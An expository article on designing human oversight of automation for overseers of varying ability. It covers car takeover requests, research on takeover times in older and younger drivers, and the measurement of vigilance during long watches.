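# Designing human oversight of automation for overseers with widely varying abilities

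## What an overseer of automation has to do, and how abilities differ

Human oversight of automation means having a person watch an automated system and correct, stop or replace it when it goes wrong. Airline pilots do this with autopilots, control-room staff with nuclear reactors, radiologists with software that reads scans, and office workers with AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also warn that poor design can leave a person responsible for preventing harm without any real means of doing so. Overseers differ a great deal in speed, attention, knowledge and trust in the machine.

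BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced a car for German customers that allowed drivers to turn to other activities at up to 60 km/h. A driver in a motorway traffic jam might be reading the news on the car's central screen when roadworks appear and the lane markings stop. The car cannot continue alone, so it sounds a takeover request, the signal by which a system asks the overseer to take control. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the approval rules for such cars, requires the screen to switch off at the same moment. The car keeps driving and must escalate its warning within four seconds. If the driver still does nothing, the car must stop with its hazard lights on. It may not begin this stop until ten seconds after the request, except after a severe failure.

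The transfer of control from car to driver is a handoff. The automatic stop is a safe fallback, which is what the system does by itself if no human responds adequately. An AI agent's fallback might be to pause.

### The five steps of oversight

An overseer has to watch the system, notice that something is wrong, understand what it means, decide what to do, and act. Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. It helps to split monitoring into watching and noticing, because a person can look straight at a display and still miss the fault on it. The table compares the reading driver with a radiologist who checks software for detecting bleeding in head scans, an example from Gaube and colleagues.

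| Step | The reading driver | The radiologist | Abilities it mainly draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Does not watch until the request comes | Compares report after report with the scans | Sustained attention; the habit of checking a machine that is usually right |
| Notice | Hears the warning and looks up | Spots a bleed that the software missed | Sight, hearing, quick shifts of attention |
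| Understand | Sees that the markings have gone and cones narrow the lane | Recognises a danger to the patient | Knowledge of the task and of the machine's weak points; working memory |
| Decide | Chooses between braking and steering | Chooses to overrule the software | Judgement under time pressure; willingness to contradict a machine |
| Act | Presses the pedal or turns the wheel | Rewrites the report | Speed and skill of movement; the authority to intervene |

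The steps and abilities match only roughly. Training, for instance, helps with all five steps. Some failures have nothing to do with the overseer's ability. Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems, and that an intervention has to be available and workable in the situation. Even an excellent driver will miss a warning light hidden behind the steering wheel rim. When some people fail at a step, the designer should first check whether anyone could have succeeded.

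### Three ways of involving a person

In some arrangements, a person approves each action before the system takes it. For example, a radiologist signs every report that the software drafts. A driver with BMW's newer motorway assistant approves lane changes in this way. According to EVMagz, the car changes lanes by itself once the driver confirms with a glance. Because the system presents each decision to the person, the person needs judgement more than stamina. The typical error is automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation although available evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a radiologist might sign a report of "no haemorrhage" although the scan on the screen shows a bleed.

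In other arrangements, the system acts without asking, while a person monitors it and may intervene. The overseer then mostly has to watch and notice problems, and Gaube and colleagues consider people poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. Monitoring can fail in two ways. One is the vigilance decrement, in which overseers detect less or respond more slowly as a watch goes on, and which can happen even when they are trying hard. The other is complacency, in which overseers check an automated system less often than its reliability warrants and so miss its faults. Complacency can occur even in the first ten minutes of a shift, when an overseer is fully awake but looking at something else.

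The reading driver belongs to a third arrangement, in which the person takes over only when the system prompts them. The driver does not have to watch the road, but this works only if the system can detect when it cannot cope with a situation. The UN regulation therefore requires the car to recognise every situation in which it must return control. The car must also check that the driver is available to take over, by detecting at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. When prompted, a driver who has not looked at the road for twenty minutes must work out what is happening and respond within seconds.

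Engineers and regulators sort automated cars into levels, two of which correspond to the last two arrangements. At level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver remains fully responsible and keeps watching. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor". At level 3, the system does all the driving, but the driver must be available to take over when prompted.

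Carmakers have recently moved back from level 3 to level 2. BMW had offered level 3 as a 6,000-euro option since March 2024 but dropped it from the revised 7 Series, citing limited customer benefit and weak demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. It has continued development, according to Padeanu (2026), *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes-Benz has also shelved its version, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). The move to level 2 changes the abilities a driver needs, from responding quickly after a long time away from the task to paying steady attention throughout. The United Nations rules for driver control assistance, the kind of system now replacing level 3, hold the driver responsible for control at all times.

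### The takeover timeline

Researchers have measured the handoff most closely in driving simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, had 57 people do a memory task while riding in a simulated car at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. When the car was seven seconds, or about 194 metres, from a crash ahead, it beeped three times and showed the words "Please Take Over!". They had to drop the task, take control and steer around the crash.

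Those seven seconds are the time budget, the time the system gives the overseer between the takeover request and the point at which it can no longer cope. Now suppose, with made-up but ordinary figures, that a driver looks up after one second, has both hands on the wheel after two, and begins to steer on purpose after 2.7. The takeover time, which runs from the request to the first deliberate control input, is 2.7 seconds. What remains for the corrective action itself is the takeover buffer:

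takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time = 7.0 − 2.7 = 4.3 seconds

Liang and colleagues divide this buffer into two parts. If the driver finishes the lane change 5.5 seconds after the request, the manoeuvre takes 2.8 seconds (the safety buffer) and 1.5 seconds are left over (the comfort buffer). Any delay in starting to steer shortens the total buffer, so a driver who needs 5 of the 7 seconds to begin steering has 2 seconds left for a manoeuvre that takes 2.8.

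In terms of the five steps, the takeover time covers noticing, understanding, deciding and the start of acting, and the buffer has to cover the rest of the action. Some researchers stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, instead uses the first conscious input, which studies usually take to be a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than a tenth of the way. Its reason is that, in earlier experiments, the time people took to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed from one traffic situation to another, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. A designer who timed only the hands would therefore see little of the difference between a driver who understands the situation at once and one who is still working it out.

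### Why the average driver is a poor guide

Suppose five people take the same test and begin to steer after 1.8, 2.2, 2.5, 3.0 and 8.0 seconds. Their mean is 3.5 seconds. With a time budget of 7 seconds, a driver at the mean has 3.5 seconds left for the 2.8-second manoeuvre and gets round the obstacle. The four faster people also get round it easily, but the fifth reaches it one second before starting to steer.

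The mean does not show this, so a designer also needs a measure of spread, or how far people differ from one another. The simplest is the range, the difference between the fastest and slowest times, which is 6.2 seconds here. The most common is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the mean, which is about 2.3 seconds in this group. Percentiles are often more useful. The 80th percentile is the time within which 80 per cent of people respond, here 3.0 seconds. A designer who plans for it leaves out the slowest fifth, knowingly or not. Which percentile to plan for depends heavily on what happens to the people who take longer.

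The times are also right-skewed, meaning that most are short and close together while one is much longer. The long time raises the mean, so four of the five people are faster than average, but the mean is still far less than the time the slowest person needs.

In a 2026 review, Liang and colleagues find that takeover times are right-skewed across the literature, and they warn that time budgets based on means will underestimate what slower drivers need. In one set of results they tabulate, drivers who were watching a video responded to a vibrating signal after 2.18 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.33 seconds. If those times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about one driver in twenty would have responded before the signal came. That is impossible, so the spread must lie mostly on the slow side.

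Takeover times vary much more with circumstances. An earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, which the review also cites, found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds in different studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. These are differences between group averages in different tasks and traffic, so they do not measure the gap between a fast person and a slow one.

### No single weakest overseer

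Overseers can't be ranked in a single order from best to worst, because the five steps draw on different abilities and someone who is weak at one step may be the strongest in the group at another. A designer therefore can't simply find the weakest overseer and build for that person. For example, a newly licensed driver may be the first to brake but have no idea why the automation disengaged, while an experienced driver may recognise the problem immediately but be slow to steer.

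Suppose one overseer notices 99 per cent of faults and corrects 70 per cent of those in time, while another notices 70 per cent and corrects 99 per cent of those in time. Each rescues about 69 per cent of cases, so a test that counted only rescues would rate them equally. More time to respond would help the first but do almost nothing for the second, who needs a better alarm. The weakest overseer is therefore the person least able to do a given oversight task among those admitted to it, and may be a different person for each task.

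Even a modest sample of drivers varies in many of these ways at once. Participants in the simulator study by Liang and colleagues were 18 to 72 years old and had driven for 1 to 55 years. On five-point questionnaire scales, their trust in automation ranged from 2 to 5 and their takeover skill from about 2.6 to 4.9. Age alone does not identify the drivers who are slow to take over. Of two experiments that the 2026 review compares, one found older drivers slower and the other found no significant difference.

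One person's abilities also vary from hour to hour. The review distinguishes drowsiness, a strong pull towards sleep, from fatigue, an exhaustion that can come from hard mental work or monotony, and notes that a driver may be fatigued without being drowsy. Either can slow a normally quick overseer for an afternoon, and an entry test would not reveal this.

A designer who faces such a group has four options. The first is to design for the weakest overseer, for example by allowing enough time for the slowest driver to respond. The second is to adapt the timing, signal or recipient of the handoff to the overseer's measured ability or present state. The third is to restrict who may oversee, through a test or a licence. The fourth is to rely less on the person, perhaps with a safe fallback good enough that nobody's safety depends on a response within seconds.

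## Measuring how quickly people of different ages take over

A designer choosing among these options first needs to know how quickly people take over. Researchers have mostly compared younger with older drivers, since reactions slow with age and older people could gain a lot from a car that does most of the driving. Results conflict on whether older drivers take over more slowly, and the reasons for the conflict are more useful to a designer than any single average.

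### How to run a takeover measurement

*Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving on driver's takeover* (Li, Blythe and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical experiment, which compared 37 drivers aged 20 to 35 with 39 aged 60 to 81 in a simulator at Newcastle University. Each participant sat at a steering wheel and pedals in front of five large screens. The simulated car drove itself for one minute, at 30 mph on a city road for some participants and at 60 mph on a motorway for others.

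Every participant watched the road on one drive and did a distracting task on another, in random order. The task was to read aloud from a tablet 45 degrees to the left of the steering wheel. Reading aloud let the experimenters confirm that participants were reading, and the tablet's position made them turn their faces away from the road.

Then a stationary car blocked the lane ahead. The driver saw a red message and heard a spoken warning to take over, and had to change lanes to get past. The time budget was 20 seconds, or 536 metres at 60 mph. Earlier experiments with older drivers had allowed 4.5 to 7.5 seconds.

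Li and colleagues measured three durations, each starting at the takeover request. Reaction time ended when drivers had their eyes on the road, hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals. Takeover time ended, as usual, with the first deliberate movement of the wheel or a pedal. Indicator time ended when drivers signalled the lane change, which shows roughly when they had decided what to do.

A driver who swerves at once into an occupied lane has an excellent takeover time, so experimenters measure the quality of the takeover separately. One common measure is the time to collision:

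time to collision = distance left to the obstacle ÷ speed

Li and colleagues calculated it for the moment when the car had moved clear of the obstacle. A driver who gets clear with 134 metres left at 60 mph (26.8 metres per second) has 5.0 seconds in hand. They counted anything below 1.5 seconds as a critical encounter. To judge how violent the manoeuvre was, they combined the strongest acceleration or braking with the strongest sideways acceleration:

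resulting acceleration = √(longitudinal² + lateral²)

For example, braking at 3 m/s² while swerving at 4 m/s² gives a combined acceleration of 5 m/s². The researchers also calculated how much the steering angle varied and counted collisions.

### What the experiments found

The overall average takeover time of 2.72 seconds comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The researchers tested for age differences in three ways and found no consistent effect.

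They first compared age groups within the same experiment, which keeps everything except age the same. Only six experiments allowed this, though the age gaps were mostly large, such as 23 against 67 years and 20 against 70. The comparison showed no clear effect of age. But with six experiments, their statistical method can reach significance only if all six differences point in the same direction, so it would have missed a moderate effect if one experiment had gone the other way.

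Zhang and colleagues then compared averages across experiments. Groups with a higher average age were somewhat slower to take over, with a correlation of 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But experiments with older groups also tended to use less urgent situations, in which people of any age take longer. Based on the rank correlations reported in the paper, this link with urgency would by itself produce about half of the apparent effect of age. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that included many influences at once and allowed for differences between experiments. They left age out of the final model because it did not improve the predictions enough.

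Other influences were much easier to detect. Within experiments, holding a device in the hand added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, and a longer time budget added 1.35 seconds. People responded one second sooner the second time they had to take over than the first.

In one of the experiments in the meta-analysis, Körber and colleagues (2016) compared 36 younger and 36 older drivers with a time budget of seven seconds. Some drove without a distracting task and others answered quiz questions over a hands-free phone. Across the six combinations of task and traffic that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the younger drivers took an average of 3.26 seconds to take over and the older drivers 3.11, and the older drivers were quicker in five of the six. Heavy traffic slowed drivers more than age did, adding about a second for both groups. After taking over, the older drivers braked more often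 and harder, and kept a longer time to collision.

Clark and Feng (2017) let drivers choose their own distraction. Li and colleagues report that the younger drivers preferred electronic devices, while the older ones preferred conversation and took over more cautiously and steadily. Takeover took an average of 2.07 seconds with a time budget of 4.5 seconds and 1.91 seconds with a budget of 7.5 seconds. Only the older drivers responded faster when they had more time, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Letting drivers choose makes the experiment realistic but hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that older drivers engage less in other tasks, and Li and colleagues as evidence that they become more absorbed in them.

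In the Newcastle experiment, age made a clear difference to takeover time only when drivers had been reading aloud. After watching the road, the older group took over in 2.35 seconds on average and the younger group in 2.60. After reading, the older group took 4.47 seconds and the younger group 3.10. Reading therefore slowed the older drivers by 2.12 seconds and the younger drivers by half a second.

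The older readers needed 2.92 seconds to get their eyes, hands and feet into position, against 2.12 for the younger readers. That accounts for 0.80 of the 1.37 seconds between the groups. The older readers lost the other 0.57 seconds between being ready and making the first input. The time people needed to get ready clearly differed between the groups here, though it may hardly change from one traffic situation to another. A later verbal prompt to look up and take the wheel, which Li and colleagues suggest, would address only the larger part of the delay, the time spent getting ready.

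*Impact of Age on Takeover Behavior in Automated Driving in Complex Traffic* (2022) reports a simulator experiment in Beijing in which the difference between age groups depended on the task in much the same way. The experiment compared three age groups, with 13 drivers aged 61 to 82 in the oldest. After watching a video, the oldest and youngest groups both took 3.73 seconds to take over. After reading and sending messages on a phone, the oldest group was about 0.6 seconds slower than the others.

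| Experiment | What drivers did before the request | Time budget or warning | Older group's average minus younger group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Körber and colleagues, light traffic | Nothing else | 7 s | −0.17 s |
| Körber and colleagues, light traffic | Answered a quiz by hands-free phone | 7 s | −0.14 s |
| Li and colleagues | Watched the road | 20 s | −0.25 s |
| Li and colleagues | Read aloud from a tablet | 20 s | +1.37 s |
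| *Impact of Age on Takeover Behavior in Automated Driving in Complex Traffic* | Watched a video | 5 or 10 s | 0 s |
| *Impact of Age on Takeover Behavior in Automated Driving in Complex Traffic* | Read and sent messages on a phone | 5 or 10 s | about +0.6 s |

Older drivers have also done worse on long drives. *Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024), a study listed by Coventry University, tested 42 older drivers (65.5 years on average) and 40 younger ones (37.2 years) in a partially automated car, where the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. A hazard appeared either about 7 or about 38 minutes into the drive. The older drivers took longer to take over and held their lane less steadily, even though they were less drowsy and spent less time looking at other things. The study attributes the difference to cognitive decline.

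Of the 14 simulator studies with older groups in a 2022 review, five found poorer takeover performance among older adults. The review also concluded that most of the studies found older adults slower overall, with mixed results on takeover quality. These findings are consistent only if a longer takeover time alone did not count as poorer performance.

Newer work suggests an age difference but does not settle the matter. In *Directional vibrotactile takeover requests on a wrist-worn device*, Lo and Huang (2025) sent takeover requests as vibrations to the wrists of 20 younger and 20 older adults, and the younger adults reacted faster. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) states that older people generally take longer, which is a stronger claim than the larger meta-analysis supports.

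### Why the results conflict

The table suggests that age differences depend a good deal on the distracting task. They appear after reading and texting, which keep drivers' eyes and attention on a text, but not when drivers watch the road or talk on a hands-free phone. Li and colleagues point out that drivers in earlier experiments could interrupt their tasks whenever they liked. Someone answering quiz questions can glance at the road every few seconds and will have a rough idea of the traffic when asked to take over, while a driver who has to keep reading aloud will have none.

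The video task in Beijing fits this account less well, because it also occupied the eyes but produced no age difference. Perhaps people find it easier to stop watching a video than to leave a message half-written. Miller and colleagues (2016) also found no effect of age when participants read a story on a handheld tablet, although these participants could look up at any time before the request to take over.

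Li and colleagues give more weight to another explanation, the long time budget. In an emergency everyone acts as fast as possible, so age groups may differ little. With 20 seconds available, people can take over at their own pace, and older people may choose a slower one. But the same drivers also had 20 seconds when they were watching the road, and the older group was no slower then. A long budget may allow an age difference to show, but it can't explain this one by itself, because the difference appeared only when the drivers had been reading.

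Urgency also affects what takeover time measures. Zhang and colleagues distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. A driver with plenty of time may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first, so the takeover time reflects a choice. A cautious older driver may also grab the wheel immediately without needing to, and so match a younger driver who could have been faster but saw no reason to hurry. To measure ability, an experimenter has to make the situation urgent or instruct people to respond as quickly as they can. A designer usually needs to know both how quickly people can take over and how long they take when nobody hurries them.

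Results also conflict because studies recruit different people. Li and colleagues recruited active drivers with valid licences, partly through a group of older volunteers who advise on research. Such samples leave out people who have given up driving or who would find a simulator too tiring. Hajian, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests*, studied the faces of older drivers with and without cognitive impairment. In more demanding road conditions, the healthy drivers became more alert, while those with an impairment showed less arousal. An experiment with only healthy volunteers would miss this difference. Very old people are also scarce in these studies. Nobody in the Newcastle sample was over 81, and Zhang and colleagues repeat a call for studies of drivers above 80.

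In the Newcastle sample, differences in driving experience and recent practice may have hidden some of the effect of ageing. The older drivers had decades more experience, and they also drove more. Only 16 of the 39 older drivers drove less than 6,000 miles a year, compared with 28 of the 37 younger drivers. Comparing the older drivers with young people who drive as much might have shown a larger gap.

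Because the samples are small, many of the results depend on chance. In the experiment by Körber and colleagues, takeover times within a group had a standard deviation of about 1.2 seconds. With that much variation, an experiment with 36 people in each group and one takeover per person has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.8 seconds. It would need about 90 people in each group to detect a difference of half a second equally reliably. Most of the comparisons here have fewer than half that number, so a finding of "no significant difference" often means that the experiment was too small to reliably detect a modest difference.

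In 92 of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, the same people went through several conditions. People's second takeover is about one second faster than their first, so an average over several takeovers describes people who are getting used to the task. A driver who has had to take over only once in a year is like a first-time participant. Experimenters should therefore report the first takeover separately, even though this leaves less data.

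Average takeover times usually exclude people who never respond, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The Beijing experiment recorded 672 takeovers and left out the two in which the driver failed to take over. Two cases hardly affect an average, but these are the most important ones in the data for a designer, and an age comparison that leaves them out can't show which age group they came from.

Nearly all of this work took place in simulators, and only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Participants in a simulator may see little reason to hurry because a crash can't hurt anyone. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. The drivers and their expectations may also have differed, so the gap doesn't show that people are simply faster on the road. Drivers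 can take far longer when nothing is urgent. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites noncritical takeovers that took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues expect simulators to show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size in seconds.

The results conflict partly because studies define takeover time differently. The Beijing experiment measured the time until the driver switched the car to manual mode, whereas Li and colleagues measured the time until the driver moved the wheel or pedals. Measures of takeover quality vary even more. Cao, Zhou and colleagues find in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* that the lack of a standard set of measures makes results difficult to combine.

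Hard braking can improve one measure of a takeover and worsen another. In the experiment by Körber and colleagues, the older drivers braked harder and kept a longer time to collision, which looks like sensible caution. Li and colleagues measured a higher resulting acceleration among their older drivers (2.95 against 2.26 m/s²) and treated it as a sign of worse control. Whether braking hard was a good decision depends on the distance ahead and the traffic behind, which neither measure includes.

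Takeover speed is also a weak guide to takeover quality. Among the Newcastle drivers who had been reading, those who took longer to take over also had less time to collision, but the correlation was only −0.245, so takeover time accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in that measure. Li and colleagues found no significant relation among those who had been watching the road. Averaged over both conditions, the older group had as much time to collision as the younger one, and they interpret this as a sign that the extra time older drivers took made up for their slowness. After reading, however, the older drivers had 8.68 seconds to collision and the younger ones 10.14, so the compensation was incomplete in that condition. Nobody crashed, but the single critical encounter (1.38 seconds) involved an older driver who had been reading.

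### How far two age groups overlap

Even if older drivers are slower on average in some situation, a designer still needs to know how often an older driver is slower than a younger one. An experiment that Li and colleagues published in 2018 gives figures suitable for estimating this. It tested driving in bad weather, according to Li's 2019 thesis, *Investigating Older Drivers' Takeover Performance and Requirements*. In the condition that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers had been reading and the situation was not urgent. The younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.79), and the older drivers took 4.33 seconds (standard deviation 1.84).

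Because takeover times are right-skewed, a log-normal distribution usually fits them better than a symmetrical bell curve. It describes quantities whose logarithms follow a bell curve. The average μ and the variance σ² of these logarithms follow from the figures in seconds:

σ² = ln(1 + SD² ÷ mean²)

μ = ln(mean) − σ² ÷ 2

This gives σ² = 0.220 and μ = 1.174 for the younger drivers, and σ² = 0.166 and μ = 1.383 for the older drivers. Half of the younger drivers would then respond within 3.2 seconds, and half of the older drivers within 4.0 seconds.

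If we pick one driver at random from each group, the difference between the logarithms of their times (older minus younger) also follows a bell curve. Its average is 1.383 − 1.174 = 0.209, and its standard deviation is √(0.220 + 0.166) = 0.621. The older driver is faster when this difference is below zero, which is 0.209 ÷ 0.621 = 0.34 standard deviations below the average. About 37 per cent of pairs fall below that point.

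In pairs of one older and one younger driver, the older driver takes over faster about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if age made no difference. In a sample with equal numbers from both groups, age group would account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the logarithms of the takeover times. The rest comes from differences among people of similar age and from whatever made the same person quick or slow on that occasion.

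The calculation assumes that both groups' takeover times follow log-normal curves and that the experiment measured their averages and spreads accurately. It also compares typical pairs, whereas a time limit depends on the slowest people in each group. A rule that gave extra time only to older drivers would still leave out many slow younger drivers.

### What age does and does not predict

Age predicts how much an absorbing task slows a driver's takeover better than it predicts how quickly the driver takes over in general. The experiments give designers reason to expect a longer delay, on average, when older drivers have been reading or writing, but much less reason to expect one when they have been watching the road for a short time. The Coventry results suggest that this may change over a longer drive.

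Age is also related to how people drive after they take over. Older drivers in Newcastle varied their steering angle more, with a standard deviation of 8.5 degrees against 5.2 for younger drivers. But in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who kept a larger safety margin, measured as minimum time to collision, tended to be older. They also tended to trust the automation more and use driver assistance less often. Distance driven and age were the two strongest predictors of this margin, ahead of the drivers' own ratings of their takeover skill.

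Some of the differences people attribute to age may come from abilities that vary within every age group. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, gave computer tests to 35 drivers under 35 and 35 drivers over 65. The tests measured executive function, the mental processes that update memory, suppress wrong responses and switch between tasks. The drivers then had four seconds to avoid a stationary truck in a simulator. The older drivers scored lower on the tests and steered less steadily when they had been doing another task. Drivers with better executive function also tended to steer more steadily after the takeover. This is consistent with a decline in these abilities causing part of the age difference, although a correlation can't prove it.

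Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, compared age with measured abilities more directly. They tested the abilities of drivers aged 20 to 60, then gave them eight seconds to avoid a stationary vehicle while two faster cars approached in the next lane. Of the 113 drivers they analysed, 50 collided. Their best statistical model used five measures, and age was not one of them, although it was available to the model. Drivers were more likely to succeed if they had a good memory for positions, could follow a moving target accurately by hand and drove many kilometres a year. Surprisingly, drivers who were better at suppressing responses were more likely to crash, perhaps because they had concentrated too hard on the reading task.

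The model classified 71 per cent of the drivers correctly. Predicting success for everyone would have been right for 56 per cent, so the tests helped, but many errors remained. Schnebelen and colleagues also chose this model from more than 32,000 combinations of measures by its performance on the same drivers, so it will probably do worse on new ones. The model is too inaccurate for deciding whether a particular person may oversee a car. The result does suggest that designers should measure takeovers and the relevant abilities directly before using age as a substitute. The sample included no one over 60, so the experiment can't show whether age would improve predictions for people in their seventies and eighties.

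## Measuring and protecting attention during long watches

Most takeover experiments last only minutes, but someone supervising a level 2 car or a control room may have to watch for hours, and reacting quickly won't help if they don't notice the fault.

### Two tests of vigilance

In 1943 Norman Mackworth began to study why British Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He built a blank clock face with a single pointer that moved in small, regular steps. Participants had to respond when the pointer occasionally made a double step. Most people can do this easily for a few minutes, but the test lasted two hours. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* says the decline in performance that Mackworth found began at about 30 minutes.

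The Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART) requires the opposite response. *Age differences in sustained attention tasks* (Vallesi, Tronelli and colleagues, 2021) describes the original version, which takes about four minutes. A digit from 1 to 9 appears roughly every 1.15 seconds, and the participant presses a key for every digit except 3. Because only 11 per cent of the digits are 3s, pressing soon becomes automatic, and people whose minds have drifted press for the 3 as well. Psychologists call this an error of commission, and a failure to press for any other digit an error of omission.

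The two tests can rank the same people differently because the clock test counts missed presses and the SART mainly counts extra ones. An overseer who presses only when certain will miss some double steps on the clock but make few errors on the SART. One who presses at the first hint will do well on the clock and badly on the SART, though neither is necessarily more attentive. Poor eyesight also matters more when the signal is a small change on a display than when it is a large digit.

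Each test resembles a different kind of oversight. A clerk who reviews an AI agent's actions one by one usually clicks "approve" and must hold back for the rare bad action, as in the SART. An operator monitoring a chemical plant responds only when something changes, as in the clock test. A designer should choose the test that requires the same response as the job. Even then, a four-minute test with digits can't show whether the clerk would recognise a fraudulent payment.

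Signal detection theory separately measures how well people can tell faults from normal events and how willing they are to report faults. It uses the hit rate H, the share of faults a person reports, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of normal events the person reports as faults. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28.

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

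criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher criterion means that the person wants more evidence before reporting a fault. Suppose an overseer starts a watch by reporting 90 per cent of faults and 10 per cent of normal events, which gives a sensitivity of 2.56 and a criterion of 0. An hour later the figures are 70 per cent and 2 per cent. Sensitivity is still 2.58, but the criterion has risen to 0.76, so the overseer can distinguish faults from normal events as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 10 per cent, sensitivity would have fallen to 1.81. The overseer misses 30 per cent of faults in both cases, so a designer has to record false alarms as well as misses to tell them apart. An instruction to report doubtful cases might help an overseer whose criterion has risen, while a loss of sensitivity calls for a rest or a clearer display.

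### Why attention fades

The vigilance decrement has two main explanations. According to the resource account, watching gradually uses up a limited supply of attention. Performance should then decline faster on harder tasks and sooner in people with less attention to spare, which suggests giving overseers less to do. According to the mindlessness account, monotony lets attention drift to unrelated thoughts. Boring tasks should then impair attention most, and interested people should stay attentive longest, which suggests giving overseers more to do.

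When detection declines late in a watch, a designer can look for clues to the cause by raising the stakes. If detection recovers at once, the person still had attention available. Hanzal, Learmonth and colleagues (2025), in *Age differences in motivation drive performance*, did something similar with 25 people aged 18 to 23 and 25 aged 60 to 85. For 25 minutes they adjusted the speed of a Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART) to each person, aiming for 92 per cent accuracy. They then announced a surprise extra round with a £50 prize for the greatest improvement in each age group. Both groups became more accurate, but the younger people improved much more and overtook the older ones, who had reported more motivation from the start.

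This suggests that the younger participants had been holding back effort, which fits the mindlessness account better. However, everyone had also taken a break just before the extra round, and there was no comparison group that continued without the offer of a prize, so some of the improvement may be due to rest.

### What age does to a long watch

The clock test has given conflicting results on age. Surwillo and Quilter (1964) had people aged 22 to 82 watch the clock for an hour. Those over 60 missed more double steps because their performance fell further towards the end. Giambra and Quilter (1988) gave a 62-minute version to more than 500 people aged 18 to 91 and found no age difference in detection accuracy. A study of that size would probably have detected a large difference. Giambra (1997), in *Sustained Attention and Aging*, used other vigilance tasks with samples of 457 and 427 people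 and again found no effect of age on detection accuracy, although the older participants raised more false alarms.

Older people tend to do better than younger people on the SART's main measure, errors of commission (pressing when they should hold back). Vallesi and colleagues pooled 12 studies with 832 younger adults (average age 23) and 690 older adults (average age 68). The older adults made fewer of these errors, by 0.59 standard deviations, but pressed more slowly, by one standard deviation. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen older adult would make fewer errors of commission than a randomly chosen younger adult about 66 per cent of the time. The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find that older adults make more of these errors. The difference in speed may be nearer two thirds of a standard deviation after correcting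 for publication bias towards studies that found older adults slower.

Three of the 12 studies followed performance through tasks of 30 to 50 minutes. In all three, younger adults made more errors of commission as time went on, while the older adults' errors stayed level or fell. In the two studies that also tracked speed over time, the older adults slowed down. They seem to have traded speed for accuracy, which suits an overseer who approves payments better than one who may have to brake.

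Robison, Diede and colleagues (2022), in *A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults*, used a task that leaves little room for this trade. Sixty younger and 62 older adults watched a row of zeros and pressed a key as soon as it began to count upwards, which happened after an unpredictable wait of 2 to 10 seconds. They did this 160 times in about half an hour. The younger adults slowed by about 15 milliseconds from each fifth of the task to the next, about 60 milliseconds in all. The older adults showed no clear slowing. When asked at random moments what they had been thinking about, they also reported less mind wandering than the younger adults.

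The average slowing of 60 milliseconds would hardly matter on the road, since a car at 100 km/h covers only 1.7 metres in that time. The slowest responses matter more, and the younger adults' decline was concentrated in these. The older adults' response times varied more. Their fastest responses were about as fast as the younger adults', but their slow ones were particularly slow. An overseer may therefore show no decline but still have occasional long delays, which a time limit has to allow for.

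The older groups' advantage may also come partly from how researchers recruit participants. Robison and colleagues compared students earning course credit with older people who had joined a list of research volunteers. The older group reported more motivation, more effort and less drowsiness. These differences accounted for their lower rate of mind wandering, but did not fully explain why they showed no vigilance decrement. Among employees doing the same job for the same pay, the advantage could be smaller. It may also not extend past the age of 70, after which sustained attention appears to decline, according to *Attention and vigilance functions in normal aging* (1994).

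### When the display is hard to read

Older people do worse on watches that require them to search a crowded screen or make out faint signals. In *Age-Related Differences in Complex Monitoring Performance*, Thackray and Touchstone (1981) had 45 volunteers spend two hours watching a simulated air traffic display that always showed 16 aircraft, each labelled with letters and numbers. Ten times in each half-hour, an aircraft's displayed altitude went above 550 or below 150, and the participant had a minute to notice the change.

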